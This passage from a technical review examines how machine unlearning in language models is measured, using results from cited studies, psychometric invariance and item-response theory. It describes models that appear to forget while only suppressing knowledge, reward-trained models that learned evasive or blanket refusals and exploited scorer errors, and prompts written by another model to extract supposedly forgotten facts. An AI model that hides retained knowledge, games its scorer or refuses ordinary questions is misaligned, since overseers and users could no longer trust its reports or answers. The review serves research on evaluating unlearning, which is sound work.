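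Lang and colleagues also tested ordinary computer science, such as data structures and networks, which gives their study a comparison with a subject close to the target. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in per cent, with the share of its above-guessing accuracy that was lost in brackets. Conversational fluency is scored from 1 to 10.

| Method | Cyberattack (target) | Ordinary computer science | MMLU | Fluency |
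|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 62 → 14 (100%) | 57 → 16 (100%) | 62 → 29 (90%) | 5.6 → 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 62 → 17 (100%) | 57 → 30 (84%) | 62 → 60 (6%) | 5.6 → 4.0 |
| NPO | 62 → 30 (87%) | 57 → 33 (74%) | 62 → 23 (100%) | 5.6 → 1.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 62 → 50 (32%) | 57 → 55 (6%) | 62 → 60 (6%) | 5.6 → 5.2 |
| RMU | 62 → 59 (9%) | 57 → 57 (2%) | 62 → 61 (3%) | 5.6 → 5.4 |

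Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO broke the model, as any of the last three columns shows. Gradient ascent with retain training removed most of the model's ordinary computer science knowledge along with the target, but a developer who reported only the target and MMLU scores could present it as almost perfectly selective.

### Evasion that counts as forgetting

A model can also write fluent text and still avoid the question. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, studied unlearning by reward. The model writes eight answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. They compared four rewards for unlearning ten famous people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. Before unlearning, almost every answer revealed facts about these people.

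The table shows medians for a model with 3 billion parameters. The first two columns come from RWKU, a standard test set, and show the change in how closely answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other columns, another language model labelled the answers to new questions. An answer can have several labels.

| Reward for | Target | Neighbouring facts | Reveals target facts | Useful on the broader topic | Refuses or avoids |
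|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using no forbidden words | −0.32 | −0.07 | 33% | 60% | 73% |
| Using no forbidden words and not refusing | −0.22 | −0.06 | 45% | 95% | 33% |
| A useful answer on a broader topic | −0.22 | −0.10 | 2% | 98% | 83% |
| Refusing | −0.26 | −0.13 | 0% | 7% | 100% |

The two middle rewards lowered the standard forget score equally, but one model still revealed target facts in 45% of its answers and the other in 2%. The forget score also did not reflect that the model in the bottom row refused or avoided almost everything.

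The mismatch was reversed at 7 billion parameters. The model rewarded for refusing did so in 95% of its answers to the new questions, but its forget score barely changed (−0.04). The new questions came from the same pool as the training questions, while RWKU uses other kinds of questions. The model may therefore have learned to refuse one kind of question while still answering others. If so, the forget score was the better guide to what it would still reveal.

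The scoring programs made mistakes, and training reinforced answers that scored well because of them. When asked how Marlon Brando's acting technique had influenced film, one model replied "This method is transformative", which the program counted as a refusal.

Even with the most successful reward, models learned a form of avoidance. When asked which martial art Bruce Lee had created, one model wrote about taekwondo and karate films. A model that had never heard of Lee would not normally respond this way, though it may be what a developer wants users to see. Balbastre and colleagues do not claim that the facts are gone from the weights.

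### When some nearby loss is expected

All these comparisons assume that neighbouring knowledge should survive, but developers and researchers disagree about whether it should. On one view, any loss of harmless knowledge is a sign that the unlearning was imprecise. Rinberg and colleagues point out that training can suppress two concepts just because they often appear in the same texts. A model that can no longer explain allergies after unlearning virology is less useful and no safer.

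On the other view, a model that keeps every related fact has not really lost the target. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes this. Let K be the facts a model knows and U the facts that unlearning removes. Unlearning is *deep* if the target does not follow from the remaining facts, K \ U, by a given set of logical rules. It is *superficial* if the target is removed but still follows from them. In the Mount Fuji example, where two facts about craters still implied that the mountain is a volcano, deep unlearning must also remove one of those facts. Removing both is unnecessary, so the paper also defines *minimal* deep unlearning, which keeps as many other facts as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes tracing a target back to its supporting facts and removing only selected ones.

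Which view is right depends on what the developer has promised. A developer who must delete a person's records has no reason to remove facts that also appear in other texts, but one who wants to keep users from working out a dangerous procedure may have to remove some harmless chemistry too. Even then, the developer can justify losing only the facts that help to reconstruct the target. A tester can check this by comparing how often the model loses those facts with how often it loses others that are equally close to the target. If the rates are the same, the need for deep unlearning does not explain the damage.

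The forget set can also contain facts that the model is supposed to keep. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) extracted simple facts from the news articles and books in a common unlearning benchmark. About a third of the facts in the forget sets, such as the year Orkney became part of Scotland, also appeared in the retain sets. Including these shared facts raised one measure of remaining knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%, which penalised models for remembering facts they should keep. The team counted only exact matches between extracted facts, so it will have missed some overlap expressed in other words.

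### What would count against a claim of selective removal

Almost any nearby loss can look necessary afterwards, so the developer should list in advance which neighbouring facts the method is meant to remove and how much loss is acceptable in the rest. Suppose a developer using Lang and colleagues' questions had promised to remove at least 90% of the above-guessing accuracy on cyberattack and no more than 10% on ordinary computer science. None of the five methods in the table would pass. Only two removed enough of the target, and they also removed at least 84% of the above-guessing accuracy on ordinary computer science. The two that spared ordinary computer science left most of the target in place.

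A claim of selective removal should also fail if the model responds with nonsense or refusals to harmless questions that the base model answered well, even if its average score on a broad test hardly changes. If the claim was that nobody could work out the target, it also fails when the target follows from facts the model still states. A loss on harmless questions in only one format is weaker evidence against the claim, since the model may have lost only the ability to answer in that format.

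## Does a test score mean the same thing before and after unlearning?

After unlearning with NPO, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Lang and colleagues' cyberattack questions fell from 62% to 30%. We can read this as a loss of knowledge only if the test works the same way before and after unlearning. If unlearning has changed how the model handles the questions, a model that scores 30% afterwards may know more than a model that scored 30% before.

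Tests on people can have the same problem. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes research from 1979 on a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic on average, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The researchers suspected that the programme had changed what participants counted as dogmatic, so the higher ratings may not have meant that they had become more dogmatic.

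### What has to stay the same

*Measurement invariance* is the property that people or models of equal ability can expect equal scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a formal definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every ability level y and group g.

X is the score, ξ is the ability and F is the distribution of scores. For unlearning, the groups are models before the procedure and models after it. If the test is invariant, models that know the same amount of virology have the same distribution of scores, whether or not they have been through unlearning. For a single question marked right or wrong, they have the same probability of answering correctly.

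The two groups can score differently on an invariant test. Psychologists call a real difference in ability between groups *impact*. Good unlearning should produce a large impact on the target capability without changing how the test measures it.

The definition is hard to meet, so researchers usually check it in stages. They start from the trait-and-method model without its method term: score = τ + λT + e, where T is the ability, λ is a question's loading on it, τ is the intercept and e is random error. *Comparisons of the Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance*, a study of anxiety in children, lists the usual four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

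| Level | What must be equal in both groups | How it could fail after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which abilities each question reflects | Virology questions used to reflect knowledge of virology, and now also reflect a tendency to refuse |
| Metric | The loadings λ | Knowing more virology used to raise the score a lot, and now barely does because training has scrambled the choice of letters |
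| Scalar | The intercepts τ | At every level of knowledge, models score ten points lower because they sometimes decline to answer |
| Strict | The variance of the error e | Average scores are as expected for the models' knowledge, but answers vary more from one run to the next |

To test a level of measurement invariance, researchers fit the statistical model with and without the requirement that level adds and check whether the fit gets worse. Under a common rule, they accept the requirement if the CFI, a standard index of fit, changes by less than 0.01.

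The level of invariance a tester needs depends on the claim. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* notes that metric invariance is enough for comparing correlations. To claim that a model knows less than it did, a tester has to compare amounts of ability. That requires scalar invariance, which amounts to the questions being equally difficult in both groups.

A test given twice to the same people may not measure the same thing both times. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites a finding that several widely used depression scales changed between assessments, both in which factors the items reflected and in how individual items behaved. Part of a drop in someone's total score may therefore come from a change in the scale rather than from recovery.

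### When only some questions change

Unlearning may alter some questions and leave others as they were. *Differential item functioning* (DIF) means that one question is harder or easier for one group than for another at the same level of ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the difference for a question as

Δ(θ) = δ + γθ,

where θ is ability and Δ is the gap between the groups in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If γ is zero, the gap is the same at every ability, which they call uniform DIF. If not, the gap depends on ability.

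Training that makes "1947" less probable could produce roughly uniform differential item functioning (DIF) in every question with that answer. Some unlearning methods instead make the wording of certain questions disrupt the model's internal processing. Those questions would more likely show nonuniform DIF. Knowledge no longer helps a model answer them, so the gap between original and unlearned models is widest for models that would otherwise have done best.

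A question can also show DIF because the tester has defined the ability too narrowly. Suppose a virology question also requires some chemistry, and unlearning has damaged the model's chemistry. Among models that know the same amount of virology, the unlearned ones will do worse on that question even though nothing is wrong with how they answer it.

Differential item functioning (DIF) in individual questions does not always show in the total score. Wallin and Huang point out that effects in opposite directions can cancel and that small effects in the same direction can add up. Unlearning shifts most target questions in the same direction, so the effects are more likely to add up.

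### A worked example

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Ability and difficulty are both measured in log-odds, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. In the invented example below, a model starts with an ability of 2 in virology. Multiple-choice questions have a difficulty of 0, and free-answer questions have a difficulty of 1.

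| | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88% | 73% |
| After unlearning, model A | 50% | 27% |
| After unlearning, model B | 50% | 73% |

Model A's scores are what the formula predicts if its ability has fallen from 2 to 0 and the questions are as difficult as before. The multiple-choice score fell by 38 percentage points and the free-answer score by 46, but both fell by 2 on the log-odds scale, which matches the loss of ability. Unequal drops in percentage points therefore don't show that a test has changed.

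No single ability value fits both of model B's scores at the old difficulties, because 50% on multiple choice requires an ability of 0 and 73% on free answers requires an ability of 2. The simplest explanation is that the model knows as much as before and that multiple choice has become two units harder for it.

Even this conclusion needs an assumption. Model B's scores would be the same if its ability had fallen by two units, multiple choice had stayed equally difficult and free answers had become two units easier. Wallin and Huang show that comparing two questions reveals how much their relative difficulty has changed, but not which question changed. A tester can usually dismiss this alternative explanation because unlearning has no obvious way of making free answers about the target easier. It can't be ruled out entirely, though, because Feng and colleagues' searches for text that draws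 out hazardous answers succeeded more often after NPO than before.

### Why uniform suppression looks like removal

Model A's scores have a second explanation. Suppose its ability is still 2, but multiple choice now has a difficulty of 2 and free answers a difficulty of 3. The formula again gives 50% and 27%. Under this explanation, the model has kept all its knowledge of virology, and the training has made every format two units harder.

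This happens because the score depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding any number c to both leaves every probability unchanged. A formula with a separate loading for each question and a floor for lucky guesses has the same problem if each difficulty is free to change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) conclude in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that, without further assumptions, nobody can separate changes in the questions from a difference in ability. Adding more formats or questions would not help if all of them had become harder by the same amount.

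Behavioural tests alone cannot show whether a capability has been removed or suppressed equally in every tested format. The two cases are equivalent for a user who can only ask questions in those formats. The model's behaviour differs between them only when a new format or further training undoes the suppression.

Unequal changes across question formats are more informative. In the ORT tests, gradient ascent lowered Llama 3's log-odds of a correct answer, adjusted for the retain set, by about 0.79 for fill-in-the-blank questions, 0.64 for direct questions, 0.41 for multiple choice and 0.18 for spelled answers. The four drops would be equal if the Rasch model held and Llama 3 had simply lost ability.

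However, formats may also differ in their loadings, meaning how strongly their scores depend on knowledge. A loss of ability c then lowers the log-odds of a correct answer in each format by that format's loading times c. Loss of ability alone would explain ORT's figures only if the loading for blanks were more than four times the loading for spelled answers. That seems unlikely, since Llama 3 began with similar scores on spelled answers and direct questions. But a tester can't infer loadings from starting scores and would have to estimate them from ordinary models that know different amounts.

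If scores fall equally in every format, that is stronger evidence of removal for some unlearning methods than for others. A method that suppresses particular tokens is unlikely to lower scores by exactly the same amount on fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and spelled-answer questions. A filter that reacts to a name, or training that disrupts the model whenever it reads about the topic, could easily lower them all equally without removing the capability.

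### Choosing an anchor

A tester needs an *anchor* to settle which explanation is right. An anchor is a question known to be equally hard for models of equal ability in both groups. If free answers are a valid anchor, model A really has lost two units of ability. Chen and colleagues show that, with at least three questions and very large groups, the shift described above is the only ambiguity in their statistical model, so one valid anchor resolves it.

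A wrong anchor gives a wrong result that fits the data as well as the correct one. In Wallin and Huang's example, three of five questions are equally difficult for both groups, and the other two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 units. A tester who chooses the question with the 0.8 difference as the anchor will conclude that this group is 0.8 units more able and that the three unaffected questions are unfairly hard for it.

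When researchers don't know which questions are unchanged, they often assume that most of them are. Chen and colleagues apply this assumption by choosing, among explanations that fit equally well, the one with the smallest total change in the questions. In the Rasch model, this rule is certain to work if more than half the questions are unchanged. That condition is often reasonable for a school exam, where reviewers look for a few unfair questions. But unlearning aims at every question about the target, so the dispute is about whether most of them have become harder to answer.

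For model A, the rule would always point to a loss of ability, because that explanation requires no change in the questions. The rule can also give the wrong answer when suppression is uneven. The next invented example shows changes in log-odds in five formats and two explanations that fit them.

| Format | Change in log-odds | If picture questions are the anchor | If the total change is as small as possible |
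|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −2.0 | 2.0 harder | Unchanged |
| Paraphrased question | −2.0 | 2.0 harder | Unchanged |
| Fill in the blank | −2.0 | 2.0 harder | Unchanged |
| Multiple choice | −0.5 | 0.5 harder | 1.5 easier |
| Picture question | 0 | Unchanged | 2.0 easier |
| **Loss of ability** | | **None** | **2.0** |

The model answers picture questions as well as before, yet the rule gives a large loss because that explanation requires a smaller total change in the questions (3.5) than the other does (6.5). The result also depends on the mix of formats: without the paraphrased and fill-in-the-blank questions, the rule would put the loss at 0.5. A tester could therefore make unlearning look more successful by adding formats that resemble the training questions.

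Questions about subjects the model is meant to retain, such as history, are the most obvious anchors. As in the before-and-after grid, they show whether a drop in score is specific to virology or affects a question format in every subject.

A retain-set anchor, such as a set of history questions, can't distinguish lost virology knowledge from suppression triggered by the topic. These questions share the format of the target questions but not their subject, so a model that scrambles its calculations whenever the text is about viruses will still answer the history questions normally.

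Training on the retain set can also make the anchor unreliable. Suppose unlearning makes multiple-choice questions one unit harder in every subject, but training on the retained history questions makes those one unit easier. The history score would stay the same, and the tester would count the whole drop in virology as specific to the target, even though one unit of it came from the format. Retained questions left out of training are safer anchors.

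A better anchor would share the target's subject as well as its format but require no stored knowledge. One possibility is a virology question with a passage that contains the answer. If the unlearned model does worse than the base model on these questions too, something other than missing knowledge causes at least part of its failure on the target questions. If it does equally well, it can still read and write about the topic, but it might have kept the facts and become unable to retrieve them. Finding out whether it kept them would require evidence from inside the network.

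### One model or a population?

Loadings and difficulties describe how scores vary across many test-takers, but a developer usually has only one base model and one unlearned model. Sühr and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed whether a language model is an individual or a population. Some researchers treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from different people.

To illustrate a failure of invariance, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, with some randomness in its answers, and compared the results with those of 470 people. One item asks how much respondents agree that they are "inventive", which is meant to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explains 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers to this item therefore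 mostly reflect something other than the trait that the questionnaire measures in people.

The same comparison before and after unlearning could reveal a metric failure. If the loading of a multiple-choice question on virology fell from 0.60 to 0.25, a low score on it would be much weaker evidence about the model's knowledge than before.

But repeated runs are a weak basis for such an estimate. People differ in open-mindedness, while 100 runs of one model with the same instructions may differ mainly by chance. A trait that hardly varies can't explain much of the variance in answers, even if the question measures it well. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so Sühr and colleagues had to leave those items out. They report that earlier work that created variation in other ways, such as by assigning the model different personas, also found no invariance between people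 and models. The problem is worse for knowledge, because running a model again doesn't change the knowledge stored in it.

The alternative is to test many models. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 on one public leaderboard, but note that many derive from very few base models and so are not independent. Checkpoints from one unlearning run are not independent either. Sühr and colleagues also doubt that invariance holds between models fine-tuned on different material. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so an improvement in law from extra training raises the overall score almost six times as much as an equal improvement in chemistry. The higher score would not mean that general ability had risen. The same doubt applies to unlearning, because it is also further training on selected material.

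### A hundred models in eleven languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, show how such a test works with many models. They studied translation instead of unlearning, testing whether questions keep their properties when the same models are given them in another language. They gave 102 models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in seven languages. They divided the 568,900 answers into 53 sets, by language for the mathematics problems and by language and six subject areas for MMLU.

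Dhar and colleagues fitted three item response theory models to each set. The first estimates only difficulty, the second adds *discrimination*, which corresponds to the loading, and the third also adds a guessing rate. For each property, they measured how similar the question rankings were across languages, from about 0 for chance agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| Property | Mathematics | MMLU subject areas |
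|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Guessing rate | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17–0.28 |

These figures come from the version with all three properties. Noisy estimates can't explain all of the disagreement between languages about discrimination. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and compared estimates within one language, the correlation was about 0.62, while the correlation between languages averaged about 0.10.

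They then tested individual questions for DIF relative to English, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. On average, 48.3% of the other mathematics questions and 31.8% of the other MMLU questions were flagged as significantly different in difficulty. The average shift was 1.14 units in mathematics and 1.50 in MMLU. Across both tests, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 22 percentage points for a typical question and about 38 points for a flagged one.

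The 48.3% excludes the anchors. It amounts to about 90 of the 187 mathematics questions tested, or 36% of all 250 if the anchors were stable. The analysis also used the version of the theory that assumes equal discrimination for all questions, but the table shows that discrimination varies between languages, so some apparent shifts in difficulty could be differences in discrimination. If many of the 102 models share a base model, they provide less evidence than 102 independent models would, which could make too many shifts look significant.

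The choice of anchors is subject to the same limit as uniform suppression. If translation into Swahili made every question two units harder, the ranking of the questions would stay the same and the anchors would look stable. The analysis would attribute the whole change to the models' weaker ability in Swahili. It can identify questions whose difficulty changed relative to the others, but it can't distinguish a weaker model from a uniformly harder translation.

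How stable a subject looks across languages also depends on the measure. Dhar and colleagues call science questions more stable because their difficulty ranking varies less between languages. Yet their DIF test flagged 45% of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the highest share of any area, and 24% in the humanities, the lowest.

For multilingual unlearning studies, this result means that a fall from 80% to 60% in German may not represent the same loss as an identical fall in Swahili. It also gives a reason not to assume invariance after unlearning, which changes the model itself, because translation shifted a large share of the questions without changing the model at all.

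Dhar and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically applied tests of invariance across languages to benchmarks for language models. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that invariance tests are rarely run even in psychology, where they originated, and that violations of invariance are frequent.

### Matching models on an ability nobody can see

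DIF concerns models of equal ability, so a tester has to match the unlearned models with others that know as much about the target. But how much the unlearned models know is what the tester is trying to find out. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares the same models' answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, but does not interpret the differences as conventional DIF because it has not adjusted for an underlying trait.

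The total test score is a common stand-in for ability. Matching on this score would pair an unlearned model that scores 50% in virology with ordinary models that also score 50%. If suppression has made every question equally harder, the unlearned model will tend to miss the same questions as those weaker models, and none of the questions will show DIF. Matching on general knowledge instead would pair the unlearned model with models much like its base model, so every virology question would look harder for the unlearned model, whether the knowledge was gone or suppressed.

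Comparing models with the same total score can still show whether the unlearned model resembles an ordinary weaker model. Under the Rasch model, a weaker model will mostly miss the hard questions. An unlearned model might miss easy questions and answer hard ones correctly, because unlearning affected some facts more than others. A single ability score would then describe it poorly. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the missing facts are gone or hidden, since removal can also be uneven.

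Testers can detect some changes in what a score means without any matching, by scoring the same reply in two ways. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models in six languages for moral judgements about short stories. They scored each reply once by its opening "yes" or "no" and once by the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

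The models' judgements had hardly changed, but the meaning of "yes" had changed with the question. Across stories, the full sentences after negative questions correlated at 0.94 with judgements that the models gave in free sentences, while the opening words correlated at only 0.67 with the sentences they began. Unlearning on true-or-false questions could similarly change how a model uses "true" and "false", and a tester who also reads the explanation after the opening word might notice the change.

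Any measured shift also needs a baseline, because difficulty estimates vary even when nothing relevant has changed. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores across languages, points out that earlier work did not report how large a difference the same procedure gives when the language stays the same. For unlearning, a tester could apply the same unlearning method to an unrelated forget set, such as facts about invented people, and measure how far the difficulty estimates for the virology questions shift. Shifts of that size after unlearning virology would not be evidence that the training had affected virology in particular.

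## What should an unlearned model be compared with, and how much testing supports a claim of absence?

A model that has never learned a fact can still score well above zero on a test of it. Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5 knew nothing about TOFU's invented authors before training on TOFU, but Maini and colleagues still measured a word overlap with the correct answers of 36% and 44%, probably because the answers repeat much of the question. After the training, the figures were 98% and 87%. A developer who tried to bring this score down to zero would be aiming far below the score of a model that never learned the facts.

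A better comparison is a reference model that never trained on the forget set. It makes lucky guesses, repeats parts of the question and benefits from clumsily worded questions much as the unlearned model would if it lacked the target knowledge. But the two models need to match in everything else. If the reference model is weaker in general, an unlearned model that has lost the target knowledge will seem to have retained some of it, and if the reference model is stronger, some remaining knowledge may go unnoticed.

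### Forget quality

Maini and colleagues built this comparison into *forget quality*, TOFU's main measure of forgetting. For each forget-set question, a tester calculates the truth ratio (the probability of false answers relative to the true one) for the unlearned model and for the reference model. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two distributions:

D = max |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

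F_U(x) is the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is x or lower, and F_R(x) is the same share for the reference model. With n questions per model, the test declares the distributions different at significance level α if

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(2/n).

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the smallest α at which the difference would be statistically significant. Maini and colleagues read a high value as strong forgetting and a value below 0.05 as failure.

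A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and a short test detects few differences. The table shows the gap needed to fail at the 0.05 level and the p-values Maini and colleagues report for two versions of Llama 2 7B that had not undergone unlearning.

| Forget-set questions | Gap needed to fail | p-value, model never trained on TOFU | p-value, model trained on all 200 authors |
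|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 questions (33%) | 0.165 | 0.0005 |
| 200 | 28 questions (14%) | 0.030 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 400 | 39 questions (10%) | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A gap of 30% would pass with 40 questions but fail by a wide margin with 400. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on unlearning, calculates forget quality on only 20 questions about a sales contract. With that many questions, the gap would have to reach nine questions, or 45%, to fail.

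The third column shows that a model can lack the target completely and still fail. The original Llama 2 had trained on neither the forgotten authors nor the others, so it had not learned how TOFU's answers are written. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles one particular reference model, which is a stricter standard than absence of the target.

In other respects the measure is too lenient. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that writes gibberish may pass, because it can give true and false answers similarly low probabilities, although a model with random weights failed their test. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result also depends on which wording of the true answer the tester uses. Cho, Hwang and colleagues used gradient ascent to try to make a model forget two authors. Forget quality improved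 by many orders of magnitude when they calculated it from reworded answers, as TOFU does, but was far worse with the original answers. In their examples, the model still recited the original answers word for word. Even the improved value was far below 0.05, so the model still failed the test. The example therefore shows that an improvement in forget quality can mislead, but not that a pass can.

Their alternative, FADE, doesn't use a fixed list of answers. For each question, they draw 100 answers from each model and check how probable the other model finds them:

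FADE = E_R[log(p_R(x) / p_U(x))] + E_U[log(p_U(x) / p_R(x))]

Here p_R(x) and p_U(x) are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to an answer x, and E_R and E_U are averages over the reference model's answers and the unlearned model's answers. Identical models score zero. Randomness in training makes even two reference models differ a little, so Cho and colleagues use that difference as the baseline. Unlearning left many of the models further from the reference model than they were before.

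These models may have lost the target facts despite their large distance from the reference model. A reference model usually makes up an answer when asked about an unfamiliar author, so a model that had lost the facts and responded with a polite refusal would also score badly. FADE suits a developer who promises that a model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, but is less useful to one who promises only that the facts are gone.

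### Models that never read the material

TOFU's reference models need only a short round of training. To get a reference model for knowledge that a model picks up in its original training, someone has to repeat that training without the relevant texts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for the biology behind WMDP. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data with texts about dangerous biology filtered out. The filters looked for listed terms such as "phage library", and in some versions a classifier then reviewed the texts that contained them.

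O'Brien and colleagues first had to deal with weaknesses in WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right, and three other language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly, which left 868. They also prepared a cloze test of 1,076 questions, scored by the text rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range for the two main filters.

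| Test | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions, scored by letter | 52.8 | 39.9–41.2 |
| The 405 questions with shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1–56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 33.9–34.7 |
| Cloze test | 36.3 | 24.4–26.8 |

The filtered models scored about 40% on the standard test. Someone who compared that score with the 25% expected from guessing would conclude that the models still knew a good deal of the material.

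Even on the 868 questions, the filtered models scored nine or ten points above guessing. Some relevant texts may have slipped through the filters, but shortcuts could account for the whole excess. The best of the three option-only models, Llama 3.3 70B, got 54.7% of all the questions right. That includes all 405 of the excluded questions, so it must have answered about 34% of the remaining 868 correctly from the options alone. On the cloze test, where a model can't compare the options, the filtered models scored close to 25%.

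The filters might also have removed documents that gave the model practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered model and the ordinary model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

A score below the reference level is no better than a score at that level. Models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the letter-scored questions. However, further training on Wikipedia text quickly brought the knowledge back in the circuit-broken models and left the filtered models unchanged, so the lower score did not mean that circuit breaking had removed more.

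O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models questions with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well and the circuit-breaking models did badly. Missing knowledge can't explain failure on anchor questions like these, so circuit breaking must also have disrupted how the models handled text about the subject.

Filtered models are an imperfect standard for unlearning. The filters deliberately removed too much, so the models may lack harmless biology that an unlearned model should keep. Each full training run took about 15,600 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the resulting models as weaker than others of their size. A developer of a much larger model could hardly train a filtered version for every unlearning request, but could train a matched pair of small models, one with the material and one without, to see how the one without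 it scores on a given test.

### High forget quality and high leakage

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compares forget quality with what a persistent user can get out of a model. Microsoft announced it in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026. The researchers made Llama 3.2 3B forget two of the fictional authors in TOFU, who are covered by 40 questions. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles that reframed each question or pressed Llama to answer it, and rewrote the prompts that failed. A third model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any rating above 0.2 counted as leakage.

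| Method | Forget quality | Average leakage | Lowest and highest of the eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5%, 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0%, 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0%, 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0%, 95.0% |
| No unlearning | | 87.5% | |

AltPO trains the model to replace the correct answer with a plausible alternative. Leakage was 73% to 75% for the three methods with forget quality above 0.91. The study's summary mentions leakage of up to 84.3% alongside those scores, but that figure is for RMU, whose forget quality was 0.765. The differences in forget quality are also smaller than they look. With 40 questions, NPO's score of 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of five questions, and RMU's 0.765 to a gap of six.

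Gupta and colleagues conclude that high forget quality can give a false sense of security, and the measure does have too little statistical power at 40 questions to justify much confidence. The leakage figures are harder to interpret as a measure of remaining knowledge because the study reports no reference model given the same prompts. If a model never trained on information about the authors leaked 10% of the time, NPO would have closed only 19% of the gap between the original model's leakage rate and that model's. If it leaked 70% of the time, NPO would have closed 84% of the gap.

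The higher figure could be right, because answers given without the knowledge can still cross the threshold. An unlearned model said that one invented author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The reply was still rated 0.739, presumably because the rest of the sentence was right. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found the leakage verdict correct for seven. Two of the errors were wrong answers counted as leaks, and the third was a real leak rated 0.190. Across all 1,280 replies, the ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with word overlap, and models with no knowledge of TOFU score about 0.4 on word overlap.

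Rewriting failed prompts, like repeated sampling, gives a model that lacks the capability more chances to cross the threshold, so a reference model would need the same number of attempts.

The study also doesn't show how much the prompts contributed to leakage, because it gives no ratings for the original questions. Leakage was 77.5% to 82.5% even in the prompt style closest to a plain question. Much of the contrast with forget quality may therefore arise because the two metrics measure different things.

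Translated questions gave a very different result, with leakage in only 33 of 1,116 replies across seven languages. This test counted a reply as leakage if its word overlap with the correct answer exceeded 0.3. It found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the correct answers stayed in English, a reply in another script could hardly overlap with them, whatever the model knew. The original model's scores in these languages would help show whether the scoring method explains the lack of leaks.

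### Grading the measures

A tester can check a measure of forgetting before relying on it by applying it to models whose knowledge is already known. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for twelve measures in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 small models on material that included the facts about 20 of TOFU's authors, and 30 on similar material without those facts. For each measure, they calculated how often a randomly chosen model from the first group showed more knowledge than one from the second. A useless measure would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

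They also tested each measure's robustness on about 400 unlearned models. They stored the weights at lower precision, which can't add knowledge, and retrained the models on the forget set to see whether the unlearned ones recovered faster than a reference model.

| Measure | Tells knowledge from ignorance | Holds up under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 |
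| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.64 |
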